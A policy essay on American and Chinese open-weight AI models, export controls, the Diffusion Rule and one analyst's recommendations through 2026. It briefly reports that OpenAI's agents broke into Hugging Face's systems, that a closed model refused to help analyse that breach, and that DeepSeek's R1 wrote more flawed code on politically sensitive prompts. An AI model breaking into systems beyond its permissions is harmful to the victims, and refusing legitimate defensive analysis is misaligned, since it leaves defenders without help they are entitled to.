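On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and other companies published a letter making much the same argument as McBride. They warned that "premature restrictions" would drive innovation overseas (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). OpenAI signed a few days later, according to CEPA. Some signatories had a direct commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, expects open models to increase demand for its chips.

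The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that the administration had retreated from bans and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its plan for voluntary government testing of powerful models before release. The plan exempted American open-weight models, though *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, says that an open model could face review later if its abilities jumped.

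Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the US government had not added any Chinese open-model developer to its main trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

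### Beijing's draft controls

On the podcast, Heim asked whether Beijing would keep allowing open releases. McBride answered that the party would control AI as it had controlled the internet, and that he did not think China would retreat from open models.

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering such a retreat for its strongest models. The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access, and CNAS notes that the options included barring public release. The main worry was hacking, which McBride had not discussed when he answered Heim. The report came less than a month after Washington's order to Anthropic, and FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes the idea as mirroring that order.

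President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source ten days after the Reuters report, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month. Meanwhile, Chinese scholars were proposing a compromise. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that basic models should only need to be registered, frontier models should go through security assessments and export controls, and models that affect national security should generally stay closed.

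The government's draft rules of 16 October partly resemble this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies but exclude anything already public and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. The outright prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find software vulnerabilities.

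The rules were still a draft when public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies already had to register some transfers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download in October. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

McBride's forecast has held so far, since China's leading developers are still publishing weights. The claim that they will keep doing so whatever the West does is less certain. Beijing now wants to decide which models may leave the country, and its concern about hacking came partly from the capabilities of American models such as Mythos. If Beijing withheld China's most capable models, American limits on equally capable ones would no longer leave open models at that level to China.

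The draft also treats downloads more strictly than online services. Foreigners could still use a controlled model through a Chinese company's website or app, but the company might need permission to let them run it on their own servers. That would push foreign users towards Chinese-hosted services, which give China more influence than downloaded models do.

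## What McBride concluded from DeepSeek and asked of US policy

In late January 2025, people in the technology industry were calling DeepSeek's R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they had fallen behind. McBride rejected the comparison on the Just Security podcast, saying that the release "reaffirms American dominance in the field" and that the United States was still comfortably ahead.

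McBride cited computing power as evidence of American dominance. DeepSeek had to work around a shortage of chips, and it struggled to serve everyone who wanted its app once it drew worldwide attention. Heim recalled that the company had for a time required new users to have a Chinese phone number. This is good evidence that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve its customers, but weaker evidence of American dominance, because the company had still matched a leading OpenAI model within months despite the shortage.

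McBride thought the shortage was also milder than Washington had intended. After the first chip controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could legally sell to China, and smugglers brought in others. McBride estimated that the government was six months to a year behind events, and expected China to keep producing good models for another year or two before feeling the effect of stricter enforcement.

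The demand for R1 worried McBride more than the model itself. If researchers and countries would drop their work to build on a Chinese model, the United States needed something comparable to offer them. McBride thought Europe should learn from this too. It had computing power, capital and good universities, yet the advance had come from a startup in Hangzhou.

A week earlier, McBride's former co-author Ball (2025) had published a similar judgment in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, arguing that chip controls could never have stopped a Chinese company from making one good model. The method behind a reasoning model is an idea that talented researchers can discover for themselves, and they can also train on a stronger model's answers. Ball thought the controls could instead limit how much AI China could run. A country gets most of the economic and military benefit by serving a model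 to millions of people, which takes far more chips than training it once.

Ball agreed that America was neglecting open models and noted that Meta was the only American company releasing leading ones. He was even more worried about state legislatures, which analysts expected to consider as many as 1,000 AI bills that year. McBride did not mention state laws on the podcast and focused on foreign demand.

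### The forecast that Chinese models would struggle abroad

McBride predicted that under stricter controls Chinese companies were "absolutely going to struggle to bring their models to the world". That reasoning works for a closed model, because the company has to supply the computing power for every question a user asks, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. A company with few chips can therefore serve few customers this way.

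Whoever runs a copy of an open model supplies the chips. Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud service on 29 January 2025, six days before the podcast came out, so customers DeepSeek could not serve could use the same model on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre. Export controls did not prevent this, because those chips never went to China. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* makes the same point about Moonshot, which can spread its influence by publishing weights even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user.

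Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is so large that running it well requires racks of Nvidia equipment costing $4 million to $6 million each, according to *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026). Few organisations will buy their own, so most will rent access from a cloud company. K3's licence requires larger companies that sell such access to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot first. K3 is also less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* puts its average cost at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

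The forecast was wrong about the models, which had spread widely abroad by 2026, but it may still be right about Chinese companies' own services, which depend on those companies' supply of chips. McBride could also object that Washington never applied the strict controls on which the forecast was based. The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and agreed in December to sales of the more powerful H200. Stricter controls might have slowed the training of new Chinese models, but they would not have stopped Microsoft from hosting models already released.

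McBride partly qualified the forecast before the podcast ended, saying that China could run AI systems abroad on its own chips as production grew. In April 2025, McBride and a co-author wrote in the R Street Institute article that "many countries are turning away from the U.S." and towards Beijing as China released its models. They didn't name any of these countries or give figures. They also wrote that China still had the computing power it needed, but didn't explain the change from ten weeks earlier, when McBride had treated China's shortage of computing power as proof of the American lead.

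Ball's argument holds up better because it was about China's own use of AI. Microsoft can run R1 in its data centres for a bank in Brazil, but that does not give Chinese factories or the Chinese army more chips.

### Whether chip controls fit "competition, not control"

In a September 2024 Just Security essay, Mittelsteadt and McBride cited the chip controls as a warning, describing smuggling, redesigned chips and a surge of Chinese investment in domestic chipmaking. They concluded that America should put competing ahead of export controls. On the podcast five months later, McBride said the United States had "the protect side down" and that chip controls would help preserve its lead.

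These positions are compatible. Mittelsteadt and McBride objected to making controls the main strategy, which leaves room for some controls. Chips are also easier to control than software, since few factories can make the most advanced ones and customs officers can inspect shipments. A government could reasonably restrict chips while competing on models.

In a June 2024 Just Security essay, McBride blames Western restrictions for pushing China towards open technology. If that is right, chip controls encourage the Chinese open releases that McBride wants America to outcompete. The controls might still be worthwhile if they slow Chinese training enough to make up for the users America loses to free Chinese models. McBride supports both chip controls and American competition in open-source AI, but does not weigh these effects against each other.

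### The Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners were in the first tier and could buy advanced chips with few limits. Most of the world was in the second tier, where each country could import about 50,000 of the leading chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that Washington had vetted. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the third tier and could not buy advanced chips. The main aim was to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. Heim gave the example of Chinese companies building data centres in Malaysia.

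The second tier included several NATO members, among them Poland and the Baltic states. McBride thought the rule was in many ways an improvement and that these allies would still get the chips and models they needed. But McBride objected that Washington had in effect told them they were "second-class countries". McBride had heard Eastern Europeans respond that they should look to open models, and that China had the best ones.

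This is anecdotal, and it overstates how much the dispute is about tone. A cap on imports matters to any country that plans a large data centre, regardless of how Washington explains it. Ball raised the more practical concern that the rule might make Chinese chips more attractive in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

In April 2025 McBride and a co-author asked the administration to communicate more clearly about the rule. Instead, the administration withdrew it the following month and turned to separate deals with individual countries. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gained access to advanced American computing by agreeing to export controls and limits on cooperation with China.

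Washington returned to country lists in November 2026, though on a much smaller scale. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China, Russia and several other countries must now identify their users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None of these five is a NATO ally, but American and Chinese suppliers compete in all of them, so the rule still risks pushing customers towards China.

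### The recommendations and what followed

McBride's advice to Washington changed in emphasis between 2024 and 2025:

- June 2024: Western governments should revise their purchasing rules so they can use more open-source AI, fund its development, and make international agreements to cooperate on it.
- September 2024, with Mittelsteadt: Washington should use existing powers over dangerous AI software before creating new export controls. It should also develop shared technical standards with its partners, and help adapt American AI to local customs and to languages that developers have neglected.
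- February 2025: the United States should "promote" its AI at home and abroad as seriously as it "protects" its chips, and encourage a broader open-source industry. Heim had used the same pair of terms moments earlier.
- April 2025, with a co-author: besides explaining the Diffusion Rule better, the government should actively support American open models, perhaps as part of investment in other countries' digital public infrastructure. It should also adopt AI faster itself.

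The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted much of this. A later Tony Blair Institute paper calls it a pivot from a Biden strategy that favoured closed models. The plan describes open models as geopolitically valuable because they could become world standards in business and research. It leaves the decision to publish weights to developers, but tells agencies to help startups and academics get computing power and to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. It also proposes exporting American chips, models and applications to allies as complete packages. The plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls as well, so it includes both parts of McBride's proposal.

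There is no evidence that McBride influenced it. Ball, who had by then joined the White House, was its main staff drafter, but he had held these views independently. The April 2025 article quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, as already wanting to make American technology easy to export, so McBride was supporting a policy that the administration had begun to form.

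Government actions also matched some of the more specific requests. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. A month later the federal purchasing agency cleared Meta's Llama for use across government. There has been less progress on standards. The United States and nine other governments share methods for evaluating models, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes CAISI as underfunded. Washington did the opposite of what Mittelsteadt and McBride had advised on software controls when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

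Later events seem to support the advice on languages. AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on American models, Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, which has strong support for Asian languages.

American companies published more open models after the Action Plan. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) also lists Nvidia, Google, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI and the Allen Institute among the developers of open models. Amazon released its own open model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

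Washington adopted the policy McBride wanted towards American open models, and American companies released more of them. But a year after the Action Plan, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described powerful American alternatives to Chinese models as "limited at best". Government encouragement could not make a company give away its best model when it could sell access instead.

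### Kimi K3 and Chinese models in the United States

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 raised the question of whether the United States should restrict Chinese models at home, which McBride had hardly considered in his essays. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have made a difference.

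The administration had considered restrictions before. Axios reports four proposals from 2025:

- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List
- issuing an official warning about their models
- making American companies that host the models liable for security breaches
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against Chinese open models

Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and security officials had gained influence. The new options included emergency economic powers, a ban on government use, and letters from financial regulators warning companies against using Chinese models.

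The administration soon softened its tone. Notebookcheck reports that by 24 July Kratsios was publicly defending open models. The industry letter of the same day, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), never mentions China. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and asks Washington to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use, from unlawful copying. In another letter, 179 AI companies asked more directly for continued access to open models "already available worldwide".

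Hugging Face had just given the companies a useful example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, an American closed model refused to analyse the attack because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Anthropic, which did not sign the 179-company letter, opposed a blanket ban on open models but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. *Regulate, Don't Ban* accepts the tests but opposes treating China differently. Under its proposal, any model could enter the American market if it passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already makes foreign and domestic developers submit their models for review, though mainly to enforce censorship, so it could hardly object in principle to the American tests.

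*Test, Standardize, Restrict* instead proposes that the government publish test results on Chinese models, use those results to develop standards, and then bar American companies from hosting models that pose too great a risk. It cites two legal precedents, the 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and a 2025 rule against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive.

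That finding justifies testing, but the proposal also predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That prediction is too confident about security, since GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. The standards would also test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and Chinese models would probably fail that test however secure they were. If the aim is to protect users from dangerous software, common tests are better. A ban based on ideology would need a separate justification.

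Neither proposal had become policy by mid-October, when Zhou described a mix of limits on government purchasing, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for instance, had stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, as such edits can help them extract a model's reasoning. The administration took its next major step in November with the rule on foreign data centres, which restricts access to chips but leaves Chinese models available to American users.

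McBride's essays and the 2026 paper on sovereignty all predate K3. The April 2025 article, which comes closest to the question, warns that many countries will find Chinese open models appealing despite the risks, especially if America offers no alternative. An American ban would not change that. It might give companies such as Amazon and Reflection AI more customers at home, but a ministry in Jakarta could still use K3, and McBride is mainly concerned with foreign users like these.

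### Advice to middle powers

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which McBride wrote with four colleagues in January 2026, is aimed at governments like Indonesia's. It starts from the fact that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. Most countries cannot build leading models themselves, so the paper proposes that they choose between control, steering and dependence separately for each part of their AI systems. A government might keep control of sensitive data, for example, while relying on foreign chips.

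For models, the paper recommends adapting open weights to national languages and needs, and combining them with access to the best closed models. Governments should insist on systems that let them change suppliers and take their data with them. They should also sign long-term agreements with leading AI companies, with clauses against interruption.

Such a clause would have been little use in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models. A company cannot promise its foreign customers that Washington will never intervene. Domestic computing capacity and a fallback model, which the paper recommends, would have protected those customers better.

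The paper is not neutral between the United States and China, and describes China's talk of openness as a way to normalise a tightly controlled system. But it presents Singapore's dealings with both American and Chinese suppliers as a balanced strategy, and Brazil's joint AI laboratories with China as a good example of negotiated dependence. In April 2025, McBride had described China's growing technological reach as a step towards a "techno-authoritarian global order".

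The two positions are compatible if American leadership means that countries choose American AI because it is the best offer. Governments that can easily change suppliers give American companies a reason to improve their models and terms, which is what McBride means by competition. But the paper also explains how countries can avoid depending on American technology, so the positions conflict if leadership means keeping them dependent. At the end of the February 2025 podcast, McBride asked how to make sure that Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia use American systems "and not China's", which suggests the second meaning. A government that followed the 2026 advice would use American AI while it was worth having and keep a Chinese model ready as a replacement.
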